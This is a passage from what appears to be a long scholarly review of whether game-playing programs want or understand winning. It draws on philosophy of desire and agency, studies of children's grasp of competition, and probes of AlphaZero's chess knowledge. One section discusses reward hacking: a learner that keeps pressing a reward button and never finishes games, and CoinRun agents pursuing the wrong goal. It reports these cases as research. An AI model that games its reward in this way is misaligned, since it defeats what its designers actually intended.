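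They are more convincing about games. In chess or a quiz, they write, winning is by definition the only thing that could matter, so it is easy to pretend that a program built to win cares about winning. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, talked this way about the system's buzzer. Watson could buzz within 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high, but it took longer when its confidence was low. Ferrucci said that in the low-confidence cases it "sort of wants to get beaten", because it "doesn't want to look stupid".

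People usually show that they care about something by what they will give up for it. A player who cares about winning may miss dinner to practise, but she will still leave the game if the building catches fire. The noughts-and-crosses learner has nothing to give up for a win and no reason to abandon a game, so the fact that it pursues only wins is poor evidence that it cares about them. A trainer also cannot raise the stakes by multiplying every reward by 100, because this does not change the learner's choices, whereas a person usually notices the difference between playing for £1 and playing for £100.

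Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The computer scientist David Gelernter, quoted in Mind Matters (2019), said that it could win, but not because it wanted to, and that it wasn't happy when it won or sad when it lost. He said it played chess because people had designed it to, just as they design toasters to toast. But Deep Blue's engineers set much of its evaluation function by hand, so someone could agree with Gelernter about Deep Blue and still think that a program that learns from rewards has something more like a desire.

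### Reward as a kind of desire

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) is the fullest defence of that idea. A desire to win normally moves a person to act, makes her pleased or disappointed by the result, and makes winning a reward for her, in the sense that it drives a certain kind of learning. Schroeder treats reward as the essence of desire, whereas most philosophers before him had chosen action or pleasure. Roughly, a person wants to win if representing that she has won helps to produce the signal that drives this learning. The theory allows for wanting without acting or feeling, as when someone too exhausted to enjoy anything still wants her team to win.

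Schroeder based the theory on neuroscience. Haas's guide for philosophers, *Reinforcement learning*, describes the mid-1990s discovery that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows a learning rule called temporal-difference learning. The rule that works back through the learner's games belongs to the same family.

On Schroeder's theory, whether the learner wants to win depends on whether the trainer counts as part of the same system. The learner has the right kind of signal, but the theory requires the signal to come from the creature's own representation of a win. The learner has no such representation, because the trainer checks the eight lines and sends the +1. If learner and trainer count as one system, that system has a part that registers three in a row and a signal that follows and drives learning, which looks like a desire for three in a row. But the trainer could be a person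 pressing a button in another building, and it would be strange to count that person and the learner as one creature with a desire.

Schroeder's theory also has an odd consequence for the many game programs that play with fixed parameters and receive no reward once training ends. On his account, such a program wants nothing, however hard it is to beat. Critics can raise the same problem about people. If an injury stopped only a patient's reward-based learning, she would presumably still ask for dinner, and it seems wrong to say that she didn't want any.

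### Learning to act for a later result

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, doesn't ask whether reward amounts to desire. He asks whether it produces an agent, by which he means something with goals, and he starts from Fred Dretske's account of action. For Dretske, behaviour is action if three things are true of it:

1. Some internal state of the system goes along with a feature of its surroundings.
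2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes along with the feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and because the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state.

Butlin objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets them. Certain patterns of activity inside it correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learns to output "panda" in response to those patterns because of that correlation. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal.

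Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks *instrumental* behaviour, which means producing an output because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the trainer supplies the correct output for each input and one output has no effect on the next input. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a number, and each move changes what the system faces next. To do well, the system has to learn to reach states from which it can collect more reward.

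One noughts-and-crosses program learns by copying an expert's moves from a long list of positions. Another learns from rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They could end up playing identically, but on Butlin's account only the second is an agent. Only the second program's training depended on what a move led to. When X took the top left square in the game it won on the diagonal, the move earned 0, and the number for that move rose to 0.144 only because X went on to win.

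Butlin accepts that two programs with the same moves can differ in whether they have a goal, because he agrees with Dretske that a system's history determines what counts as success for it. Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why that history has to be one of learning rather than evolution or design. The usual answer is that thermostats and flowering plants would otherwise count as agents. But if learning is required, the minimax player has no goal either, even though it looks ahead to winning positions, because its programmer designed it to do so and it never learned anything. A program that looks up learned numbers in a table does have a goal.

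Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Before moving, such a program might find that playing the top left square threatens a diagonal, that O must block, and that a second threat then wins. It makes the move because of a win it has represented in advance. The description "it played there in order to win" fits this program much better than the table.

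Butlin calls the 2022 account one of minimal agency, and it makes no claim about emotion or reflection. The goal it attributes to the learner is also rather narrow. One of his examples, the program DQN, learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. It had to train on each game separately and lost its ability to play one game when it trained on another, so at any time it had, at most, the goal of scoring highly in one game.

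### What the reward does during training

In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained with reward need not seek reward. The reward hypothesis, that a reward can express any goal, is about what a designer can write down, so it doesn't show what a trained system seeks. When a reward arrives, the learning rule strengthens whatever processing led to the action. If a robot has just put rubbish in a bin, that processing dealt with rubbish and bins, so training makes the robot more inclined to put rubbish in bins. The reward explains how the robot acquired this inclination, but it need not be the robot's goal.

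The noughts-and-crosses learner partly supports his view. It chooses moves without using the trainer, so it would keep completing lines if the trainer were switched off.

But those numbers are estimates of reward, so the learner is easy to divert from winning. Suppose a programmer adds a button that X can press at any turn, which gives +1 and leaves the board unchanged with X still to move. In a position where every number is still 0, three presses raise the button's number to 0.4, then 0.784, then 1.15, already more than the +1 for completing a line. Pressing forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Because the learner sometimes moves at random, it will eventually find the button, and it will come to keep pressing it and never finish a game.

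Turner responds to cases like this by arguing that a more capable system might foresee what the button would do to it and avoid it, as people refuse a drug they expect to enjoy because they don't want to become addicted. The table can't look ahead like this. His claim is more plausible for systems that can, or that rarely try anything new. Whether a particular system ends up seeking its reward is a question for experiments.

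Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal" for two things. A *target state* is a state of the world that a system's actions tend to bring about. A *success metric* is a measure of how well things are going that learning tends to increase. For the learner, the target states are boards with a completed line and the success metric is the return. Turner may be right that reward is usually not a target state, but it can still be the success metric. A system that keeps learning while it plays seems to need a success metric, because it has to choose between a move already found to be good and one it has never tried, and it can compare them only by the reward it expects from each.

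A trainer who wants a program that wins wants winning to be its target state, but can supply only the metric. The program may instead learn a target state that only coincided with winning during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin that earned the reward. After training stops, the program keeps its target states and no longer uses the metric.

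### What reward corresponds to in people

A program learning Ms. Pac-Man receives the change in score through a dedicated channel, but people and animals receive only sensations and have to work out for themselves which ones are good. A person who wins a race sees the tape, hears the cheering and feels out of breath, but nobody sends her a +1. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) calls this the "reward paradox".

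Their answer draws on how bodies regulate temperature and thirst. An animal has desired levels, or setpoints, for things like water and food, and an action is rewarding if it brings the animal closer to them. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food. If these are treated as the sides of a right-angled triangle, the animal's distance from its setpoints is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. A unit of water reduces the distance to √(4 + 1), about 2.24, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3. The reward is therefore about 0.93 for the water and 0.16 for the food. These values would be reversed if the animal were 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water.

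Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people form similar setpoints for learned goals, which would explain why they work hard to win a race or solve a puzzle when finishing is the only apparent reward. The value of a win would then depend on what the player still wants. For example, a draw gives a chess player everything she wants if it is enough to take the title. The learner, however, receives the same +1 for every win.

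In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) objected that views like this lead to a regress. If winning is a goal we acquire by learning, that learning must itself have been aiming at something. The opposite view, that reward consists only of innate signals from things like food, sex and injury, has a different problem. It makes love, science and presumably chess mere means of producing those signals, so the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly.

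De Font-Reaulx's own proposal is that reward signals are evidence. The mind is trying to estimate a quantity that he calls "basic value", and a reward signal informs it about that quantity as signals from the eye inform it about distance. A signal can mislead, as an optical illusion can, and people can discount it once they know where it came from. This fits the father who lets his daughter win at noughts and crosses. She is thrilled at the time, but on learning that he wasn't trying she may decide that the win was worth little. The learner can't revise the value of a win in this way, since a +1 against an opponent who gave up counts as much as any other. (De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of basic value correct.)

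Another 2026 talk, Sripada's *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes how winning might come to matter to someone who wasn't born caring about it. A boy watches the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with his father. He enjoys the company and the athleticism, which people are innately disposed to like, and becomes attached to the team. From then on, the team itself is a source of reward signals.

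Sripada also argues that learning can't change what is ultimately rewarding, because learning needs a fixed standard of success. An agent that gets reward for cheese and none for grapes can end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it can't choose them knowingly and competently. Adding a higher-level reward that selects among lower-level ones only moves the fixed standard up a level. He concludes that agents built this way aren't truly responsible for what they do, and he treats whether people are built this way as an open empirical question.

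If Sripada is right, a program for which winning is the only source of reward can lose through weakness but not on purpose. The father can lose on purpose because his daughter's enjoyment also matters to him. Deliberate losing is good evidence of a concept of winning, but a system trained only to win can't provide that evidence, even if it has the concept.

### Pleasure, pain and moral status

The sign of a reward does not show whether a system feels pleasure or pain. At noughts and crosses, without discounting, rewards of −1 for a win, −2 for a draw and −3 for a loss produce the same play as +1, 0 and −1. If positive rewards were pleasures and negative rewards were pains, a program trained on the first set would feel pain when it won and a program trained on the second would feel pleasure, although they behaved identically.

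A more promising candidate is the prediction error, the difference between the reward a system gets and the reward it expected. A win worth −1 when the program expected −2 produces the same error, +1, as a win worth +1 when it expected 0. Dopamine neurons seem to signal a similar difference. But a pocket calculator can also subtract one number from another, so the similarity is weak evidence of feeling in a table with a few thousand rows.

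A being has moral status if how we treat it matters for its own sake. Some philosophers think this requires the ability to feel, while others think desires or goals might be enough. If minimal agency in Butlin's sense were enough, we would slightly wrong the noughts-and-crosses learner each time we beat it. Most people would take that as a reason to require more than minimal agency. However, Brian Tomasik argued in 2014 that reinforcement learners already matter ethically, though very little, which he thought especially plausible if sentience comes in degrees.

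*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* notes an irony in current arguments that machines have no minds because they lack emotion and perception, which humans share with animals. Philosophers once denied that animals had minds because animals lacked abilities such as calculation, which humans now share with computers. This history is a reason to be cautious about denying that winning matters to the system, but not a reason to credit the system with feelings.

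### Understanding a win without wanting one

Someone can have the concept of winning without caring about winning. A retired tennis umpire who has lost all interest in games can still explain why a player with a big lead should avoid risks, and can still notice when somebody isn't trying.

A system that has never wanted anything is harder to judge. Haugeland might allow that it could sort results but deny that it could understand a remark like "She won, and wished she hadn't". The umpire understands it because she has had wishes and regrets about other things. If having a concept depends on what one can do with it, the test is whether a system without wants would get some inferences about winning wrong. It might fail to see why the winner is avoiding her friend. But it might also learn such things from what people say and do, as systems have learned to handle clues like the one about Chicago.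 Someone could insist that the concept also requires knowing from experience what it is like to have something at stake. That requirement would exclude the system whatever it could do, and would also deny it the concepts of a debt, a promise and a threat.

Having a stake in winning isn't enough for having a concept of winning either. A terrier in a tug-of-war pulls as if it badly wants the rope, but that gives us no reason to think it can tell which of two other dogs has won.

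## How children come to understand winning

Children acquire the parts of the concept of winning over several years, such as telling wins from other outcomes and expecting an opponent to resist, so psychologists can study which parts come first. It is hard to tell from adults whether one part depends on another, because most adults have all of them.

### Boys playing marbles

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget published the best-known early study in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). He questioned boys in Geneva and Neuchâtel, aged from about 4 to 13, about marbles, a game that boys mostly learned from one another. He handed a boy some marbles, said he had forgotten how to play and asked the boy to teach him. He made mistakes during the game so that the boy would have to explain the rules. He also watched pairs of boys play each other. Afterwards he asked each boy to invent a rule.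 *Marbles and Machiavelli* (Lancy and Grove, 2011) quotes his advice to find out whether the boy thought the new rule was "fair" and "real".

Piaget distinguished four stages in how children apply rules:

1. The child handles the marbles however he likes, and develops habits but no shared rules.
2. At some point between the ages of two and five, the child starts to copy the rules he sees others following. He still plays for himself, even in company, and everyone can win at once.
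3. From about seven or eight, each player tries to beat the others. Players agree on enough rules to get through a game, but give different accounts of the rules when questioned separately.
4. From about 11 or 12, players know the rules in detail and agree about them.

One six-year-old threw his marbles at the heap without paying attention to what Piaget was doing. He thought he had won because he had thrown the marbles, and that Piaget had won for the same reason.

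Piaget thought that boys start trying to beat each other at about the age when they start to want common rules, and that the two were connected. If one boy shoots from a line and another shoots from wherever he likes, they can't compare their results, so boys who want to know who won have to agree on how to play.

The ages are less certain than the order. Marbles has many rules, and a boy may understand more of them than he can explain to an adult he doesn't know. In Lancy and Grove's summary, Piaget's four-year-old can make the right moves and take turns but has no idea how to improve his chances. He might still understand winning in an easier game. Piaget also reported that children under about ten treat rules as fixed and handed down by adults. But Grueneisen (2019) describes later studies in which five-year-olds made up arbitrary rules for their own games, taught them to newcomers and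 insisted that everyone follow them. Children of that age seem to understand that rules depend on agreement, several years earlier than Piaget thought.

### Winning a race and finishing it

A race to build a tower has hardly any rules, and because the slower child still gets to finish a tower, researchers can compare the pleasure of winning with the pleasure of finishing. Stipek, Recchia and McClintic (1992), in *Self-Evaluation in Young Children*, included a competitive task in a series of studies of children aged one to five. Children younger than 33 months didn't understand winning and losing, and they reacted the same way whether they won or lost. Older children enjoyed completing the task more when they had won. Schmidt, Hardecker and Tomasello (2016), in *Preschoolers understand the normativity of cooperatively structured competition*, conclude from this and earlier work that children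 begin to distinguish winning from losing in such races at about 3 to 3½, when they can also say correctly that they have won.

Children react to success before they understand winning. In another study by Stipek and colleagues, children aged two to five tended to smile when they succeeded at a task and look away from the experimenter when they failed. Praise increased their pleasure only slightly. The researchers proposed that children at first just enjoy making things happen, then begin to seek adults' approval, and gradually come to judge their own results.

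In the race, children began to understand the result and care about it at about the same age, as we would expect if Jackman is right that we understand winning through trying to win. But a simpler explanation is that adults cheer for winners, so children might learn the word and the pleasure together. The finding also doesn't show that a child who can say "I won" can think that somebody else won, which Evans's generality constraint requires.

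Children can easily see when a tower is finished, but they find it harder to judge a contest when they have to assess quality. In *The effects of mastery and competitive conditions on self-assessment*, children aged 5, 7 and 10 copied a drawing and rated their copies. Five-year-olds who were competing rated their own copies too highly, and older competitors' ratings were closer to those of adults. When the children only had to master the task, age made no difference to their accuracy. So five-year-olds can judge their own drawings reasonably well but have trouble doing so when they are competing.

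Smiles are also imperfect evidence of what a child understands. *Competition in Early Childhood* (Keleş, 2026), a review of 56 studies of children up to age eight, describes an experiment in which 55 Chinese and 31 Dutch eight-year-olds played a number-guessing game. Genuine smiles were more common when children played in pairs, and playing with someone else had a larger effect on how broadly the Chinese children smiled than on how broadly the Dutch children did. A child who smiles after winning may therefore be responding partly to the company. Comparing children who win with children who only finish in the same setting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

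### Taking an opponent's beads

A child can enjoy winning a race without thinking about what her opponent wants. She only has to aim to finish first, and she can treat the other child's speed as a time to beat. In *Competition as rational action*, Priewasser, Roessler and Perner (2013) used a game in which playing well depends on understanding that an opponent has an opposing aim.

Researchers tested 71 kindergarten children aged three to five. Three children at a time took turns throwing a die and collecting beads, and the first to fill her stand won. The experimenters told the children they could take beads either from a common supply or from another player's stand, which the researchers called poaching.

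Suppose two of the players each need three more beads. If one takes a bead from the common supply, she needs two and her rival still needs three. If she takes it from her rival, she needs two and her rival needs four. Her own stand fills equally fast either way, so taking a rival's bead makes sense only to a player who is thinking about her position relative to the others.

The children also heard two false-belief stories, a standard test of whether a child understands that people act on mistaken beliefs. In a typical story, Max puts his chocolate somewhere, and someone moves it while he is away. The experimenter asks where Max will look for it. Until about the age of four, most children say he will look where the chocolate really is.

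In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) explain why they expected the two abilities to go together. They think young children make sense of an action by looking for something good it would bring about. To a child who thinks this way, Max should go where the chocolate is, because that is how he will get it. In the bead game, the same child would have to see it as good both that her rival's stand fills up and that it doesn't. To see the point of poaching, a child must understand that different things can be desirable from different players' points of view.

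The results fitted this prediction. Children who passed the false-belief test poached two and a half times as often as those who failed it, even after Priewasser and colleagues controlled for age, verbal intelligence, working memory and impulse control. According to a University of Warwick press release, very few of the children who failed the test ever poached, and they didn't retaliate when other players took their beads. The lack of retaliation is striking because a child could have copied the move without understanding its purpose. The university also said that four is not a strict threshold, because passing the test mattered rather than being a particular age.

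But a child may leave other people's beads alone out of politeness. In *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?*, Proft, Hoss and colleagues (2021) therefore let children choose and also asked them what each player wanted. Their 81 three-year-olds played against Sticky, a puppet who ate stickers. Each player needed two wooden blocks to cross a painted river, and the first across won a sticker. In the competitive version, one tray held a block for the child only, and the other held a block for each player. A spinning arrow determined the tray in some rounds, and the child chose it in others.

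The three-year-olds, even those who had failed a false-belief test, did better than chance at saying which tray they wanted and which tray Sticky wanted. When they made the choice themselves, they picked the tray that left Sticky without a block no more often than chance. None of these measures was related to understanding false beliefs once the researchers controlled for age. Proft and colleagues conclude that children understand other people's desires before they understand beliefs, and may not use that understanding to compete.

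The scoring makes this conclusion less secure. A child got credit for a round only by answering correctly for both players, so guessing would average 0.5 correct rounds out of two. In the competitive version, the children who hadn't reliably passed the false-belief test averaged 0.81. But the question about Sticky was easy, since only one tray had a block for him. A child who always answered it correctly and guessed about her own preference would average 1, so an average of 0.81 isn't evidence that these children saw any advantage in keeping Sticky back. The game may also have given them little reason to care, because a child who let Sticky advance in the first round could still win in the second.

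Other work points to a gap between knowing what a rival wants and using that knowledge. In a study Keleş describes, 120 four-year-olds were better at giving somebody a false belief when they were cooperating than when they were competing. In another study, 51 children aged about three to four and a half understood stories about cooperation but had trouble with stories about sabotaging a competitor. Those who understood sabotage also tended to understand false beliefs.

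Children's understanding of winning continues to improve for years. In a card-guessing game that rewarded players for misleading their opponent, the success rate was 11% among four-year-olds, 49% among six-year-olds and 76% among eight-year-olds. From about age five, children also chose capable children as partners for a joint task and avoided them as opponents. To choose this way, they must understand that another child's ability helps them when they cooperate but hurts them when they compete.

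Children can probably recognise their own win in a simple race before they can plan around an opponent who also wants to win. It is less certain whether they need to understand false beliefs to plan this way.

### A puppet that helps the other side

If children know that players are supposed to try to win, they might object to an opponent who doesn't try. Schmidt and colleagues tested this with 24 three-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds in Germany. Each child played against a puppet, and whoever built the higher tower of disks won stickers. On each turn, a player rolled a die that showed 1 or 2, then took that many disks from either the opponent's tower or a shared one.

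Max always took two disks. On half of his turns he had rolled a 2, so he was following the rules, and on the other half he had rolled a 1, so he was cheating. Sometimes he moved disks from the child's tower to his own, and sometimes he gave the child disks from the shared tower. A child who only wanted to win the stickers would do best to keep quiet when Max gave her disks. The table gives the number of children who instead objected on Max's behalf, for example by telling him to put the disks on his own tower.

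| What Max did | Three-year-olds (of 24) | Five-year-olds (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the rules and helped himself | 0 | 1 |
| Kept the rules and helped the child | 6 | 8 |
| Broke the rules and helped himself | 0 | 0 |
| Broke the rules and helped the child | 2 | 11 |

When Max kept the rules, both age groups objected more when he helped them than when he helped himself. The age groups differed when he cheated. Five-year-olds complained about the cheating if Max was trying to win, but if he was giving disks away, they complained mostly about that. Three-year-olds were more likely to mention the broken rule when Max was helping them, and hardly ever told him to play for himself.

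Schmidt and colleagues conclude that five-year-olds understand both the shared rules of a competitive game and the opposed aims that players pursue within them, while three-year-olds can attend to only one of these at a time. They suggest that five-year-olds ignored the cheating because a game in which one side isn't competing is practically over, so there is little point in enforcing its rules. This view is close to Dummett's claim that someone who knows what winning is knows that players aim to win.

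The children may have protested for other reasons. In a warm-up task, Max had held a pencil upside down, and the children had learned that they could correct him. He had also said that he wanted to win the stickers. A child who told him to use his own tower might have been helping a confused puppet get what he wanted, without thinking that opponents in general ought to try to win. The experimenter had also told each child "you can always put the disks on your tower", which a three-year-old could easily take as a rule about where disks go. Researchers could test these explanations with a puppet who said he didn't care about winning. If children still objected, they would seem to expect something of him as a player.

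Fewer than half the children in either group objected on Max's behalf in any condition. The silence of the children who said nothing is even harder to interpret, because they may have missed the problem, been shy or wanted the stickers.

The children's own moves were weaker evidence that they understood winning than the five-year-olds' protests were. Before Max's turns, the three-year-olds took 32% of their disks from his tower, and the five-year-olds took 44%. After they had seen him take disks from them, they took 48% and 56%. None of these figures differed reliably from choosing between the two towers at random, and the two age groups didn't differ reliably from each other. The five-year-olds who had made competitive remarks before the game, such as "I will win the stickers!", took 65% of their disks from Max, compared with 38% for the rest. A child can thus expect an opponent to play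 to win even if she does little to win herself.

Schmidt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which children of about three corrected people who got the actions of a simple cooperative game wrong. So three-year-olds may know about rules from one kind of game and about winning from another, but have difficulty when a single game requires both. Piaget was probably right that children take longer to learn to compete under shared rules than to learn about rules or winning alone, though the age he gave was too late.

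### Whose children

Most of this evidence comes from a small part of the world. Piaget's boys were Swiss, the children in the bead game were Austrian, and those who played against Max and Sticky were German. Nearly all the 56 studies Keleş reviewed took place in Europe, North America, Türkiye, Israel or China, and few directly compared children from different cultures. One study used interviews, drawings and observation to examine how 31 Chinese five- and six-year-olds understood competition. They connected it with comparison, fairness and effort, and they wanted to win but often thought friendship and taking part mattered more.

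*Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* describes an experiment with children of the Hai||om, a people of northern Namibia. One child saw where the experimenter had hidden a reward and gave a hint to another child, who then decided where to look. In the cooperative version the two children won or lost together, and in the competitive version one child's success was the other's loss. Based on evidence from Western children, the researchers expected more deception in the competitive version. The Hai||om children grew more suspicious of hints from competitors but did not give more misleading hints themselves.

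These children's suspicion shows that they understood the competition, though a researcher who had measured only deception might have concluded that they didn't. A three-year-old in Salzburg who never takes another child's beads could also understand the competition. How children behave in a contest depends on what they think they are allowed to do to one another, and adults teach this differently in different places.

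### Making up a game

Children who invent rules for their own games have to decide what counts as doing well. Adults can do this when asked. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to explore a virtual room with objects such as balls, blocks and a bin, and to make up a single-player game with a way of keeping score.

The researchers translated each game into a short computer program. Suppose a player gets a point for every ball she throws into the bin. The program searches a record of what happened in the room for a sequence in which she holds a ball, the ball moves without her touching it, and it then lies still in the bin. It adds a point each time it finds this sequence. Other lines can specify how to arrange the room beforehand and when the game ends. The program is therefore a reward function that works on a stretch of history rather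 than a single state.

The parts can be reused. Replacing the ball with a block makes a new game, and so does requiring the player to stand on the bed. Throwing things at a target and stacking things appeared in many people's games, in different combinations. The researchers also built a model that recombined such parts into games nobody had suggested. When these games were of kinds that people had also invented, human judges could not distinguish them from people's games.

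This ability to recombine parts is much of what the noughts-and-crosses learner lacks. A person who can invent the ball game can say straight away what would count as success if the bin were upside down. She can also notice that the game is too easy and change it, because the score is meant to serve her purpose in playing. The program doesn't include that purpose. It also has no opponent, so it describes scoring well rather than beating somebody.

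The study doesn't establish that people store their goals as programs. The participants described their games in ordinary English, and the researchers translated the descriptions into a programming language they had designed, so some of the neat division into parts could come from that language. But people do invent games they have never played, and others understand them from a sentence or two. That would be hard to explain if each person had only a list of winning positions for each game.

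## What has been found inside networks trained to win

Anyone can read the noughts-and-crosses learner's table, but stronger programs use neural networks with millions of parameters that are hard to interpret directly. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out what a network has learned. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gave a reason to expect that they would find a lot. It proposed that a system that maximises reward in a rich enough environment will develop most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence, because those abilities help it to collect reward. For example, a squirrel that only has to avoid hunger still needs to recognise good nuts and remember where it buried them.

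AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its reward depended only on the result of each game. Nobody taught it openings or tactics, yet in Go it learned to balance attack against defence and to play safe when ahead.

The hypothesis doesn't imply that such a system will learn a concept of winning. Silver and colleagues define knowledge as information internal to the system, so even the learner's table contains some. They also expect a system to acquire the knowledge its environment requires, and AlphaZero's network needs very little knowledge of finished games. Before each move, the program runs a search that tries continuations and uses the network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. If a continuation ends in checkmate, the rules of chess, which the programmers supplied, determine the result, so the network has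 to learn what leads to checkmate but never has to recognise that a game is over.

Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. A network trained on misère chess, where giving checkmate loses, would also have to foresee checkmates in order to avoid giving them. So a network could contain a lot of chess knowledge without representing checkmate as the goal. Researchers who look inside might find a representation of the win condition, of the expected return, or only of features that correlate with winning, such as having more pieces.

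### How a probe works

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. The network processes each position in 20 blocks, and the activity after each block consists of 16,384 numbers. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Write a short program that computes the concept from the position. For "has both bishops", it returns 1 if the player has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 otherwise.
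2. Take positions from an archive of human games, run the network on them and record its activity after one block. For a yes-or-no concept, use equal numbers of positions with each answer.
3. Train the probe on up to 100,000 of these positions. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. A penalty on the weights makes it rely on only a few of the numbers.
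4. Test the probe on positions that it hasn't seen. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, so 90% correct counts as 0.8.
5. Repeat this for every block and at many points in training.

The probe has to be simple, because a more powerful one could work out the concept by itself. A weighted sum can't even detect three in a row from the squares of a noughts-and-crosses board. Suppose that O has the bottom left and bottom middle squares, and X has three marks in one of these arrangements:

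| X's marks | Completed line? |
|---|---|
| Top left, top middle, top right | Yes |
| Middle left, centre, middle right | Yes |
| Top left, top middle, middle left | No |
| Top right, centre, middle right | No |

Together, the two won boards use the same six squares as the two others, so both pairs have the same combined total, whatever the weights. The probe therefore can't put both won boards above its cut-off and both of the others below it. If a probe of this kind could detect completed lines from a network's activity, the network would have done part of the computation needed to detect them.

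McGrath and colleagues therefore ran each probe on the raw position as well, to see what the network had added. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the method wouldn't find structure where there was none. Other researchers use a copy of the network with random parameters as a control.

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information. The probe may also have found a different feature that usually accompanies the concept, and McGrath and colleagues say that probing can't distinguish the concept from such a feature. On a theory like Dretske's, the activity a probe detects would represent winning only if its function were to track wins, and probing can't establish that either.

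### Changing the activity

Activation patching is one kind of intervention. Researchers start with a chess puzzle and an altered copy that has a different best move, perhaps because one pawn has moved. They run the network on the original puzzle but replace the activity at one place inside it with the activity the altered copy produces there. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move, the activity at that place must have carried information that affected the choice.

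Researchers can also set part of the activity to zero (ablation) or add a fixed pattern to it (steering). All these methods can push the network into an internal state that it would never reach in play, so that its later computations stop making sense, a risk that McGrath and colleagues mention.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero's network through a million training steps. Many concepts started becoming more readable around step 32,000, and a second training run gave very similar results.

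"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" examined which concepts best predicted the network's estimate of a game's result. Material, meaning the pieces each side has, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and the mobility of the pieces followed from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative importance of the different pieces was close to the values that beginners learn. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, looked at sample games before seeing these measurements. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude understanding of what pieces were worth, and that the version at 32,000 had a solid one.

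Material and king safety correlate with winning, but a player can be ahead in both and still lose. The estimate of the result is an expected return, and the network outputs it directly, so researchers don't need a probe to find it.

One of the concepts, whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, was much closer to the win condition. A probe could detect it accurately, and the probe's accuracy rose from block to block, which suggests that the network computes it gradually. The value estimate alone can't easily explain the result, because a player who faces a mate threat can often stop it and may even be winning. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network considers the opponent's possible moves and their consequences.

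To do that, the network must have some way of telling moves that give mate from moves that don't. This could be a general test for checkmate applied one move ahead, or a collection of common mating patterns that covers most positions in the archive. The probe's score doesn't show which. The study included no interventions on this activity, so it doesn't show whether the network uses it to choose moves.

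### Two agents on small boards

Few research groups can afford to train a system like AlphaZero. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained agents on two smaller versions of chess and probed each for the same four concepts.

| Concept | Agent on a 4×5 board | Agent on a 6×6 board |
|---|---|---|
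| Has more pieces than the opponent | Appeared early in training | Readable from the start |
| Can capture the opponent's queen | Appeared soon afterwards | Developed during training |
| Checkmate is available | Appeared after about 50 rounds of training | Readable from the start |
| Is in check | Only weakly readable throughout | Developed throughout training |

Hammersborg and Strümke describe the checkmate concept inconsistently. In a table they define it as checkmate being available, and in the discussion they call it a guaranteed win. These descriptions agree, since a player who can give mate at once has a certain win. But in the captions they describe it as the opponent being able to give mate in one move, which is a threat of losing. The result therefore shows that something about imminent checkmate became readable, but not clearly which player could give mate.

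Information about checkmate could be read from the larger agent even before training, when the agent couldn't play and so wasn't using that information to win. Hammersborg and Strümke think the information was readable because this network was larger and had connections that carry its input past some of the layers. The smaller agent's result is stronger evidence of learning, because the concept appeared only as the agent trained.

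The weak result for check is odd, because the smaller agent played so well that nearly all its games ended in draws, the correct result on that board. Checkmate is a check that the player can't escape, so someone who understood checkmate from its definition would also recognise check. The agent may have learned which positions allow mate without learning the parts of the definition. Or it may have stored check in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that an agent needs to detect check mainly to predict which moves are legal, and that this matters less on such a small board.

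One proposed explanation for why the agent learned about material first is that having more pieces is a simple guide to who will win. A very weak player wins mostly by accident, and extra pieces make those accidents more likely. But this doesn't guarantee that the agent itself connects material with winning.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers have to choose a concept before they train a probe to find it, so probes can only find concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for new concepts by looking for patterns of activity that could explain why it chose one plan over another. They kept a pattern only if another program could learn from examples of it and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

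The patterns had no names, so the researchers turned each one into a set of chess puzzles and gave the puzzles to four of the world's best grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters chose its moves more often in new puzzles. Four players are too few to show how well such teaching works, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the results suggest that AlphaZero's network contains useful ideas that the grandmasters didn't already have.

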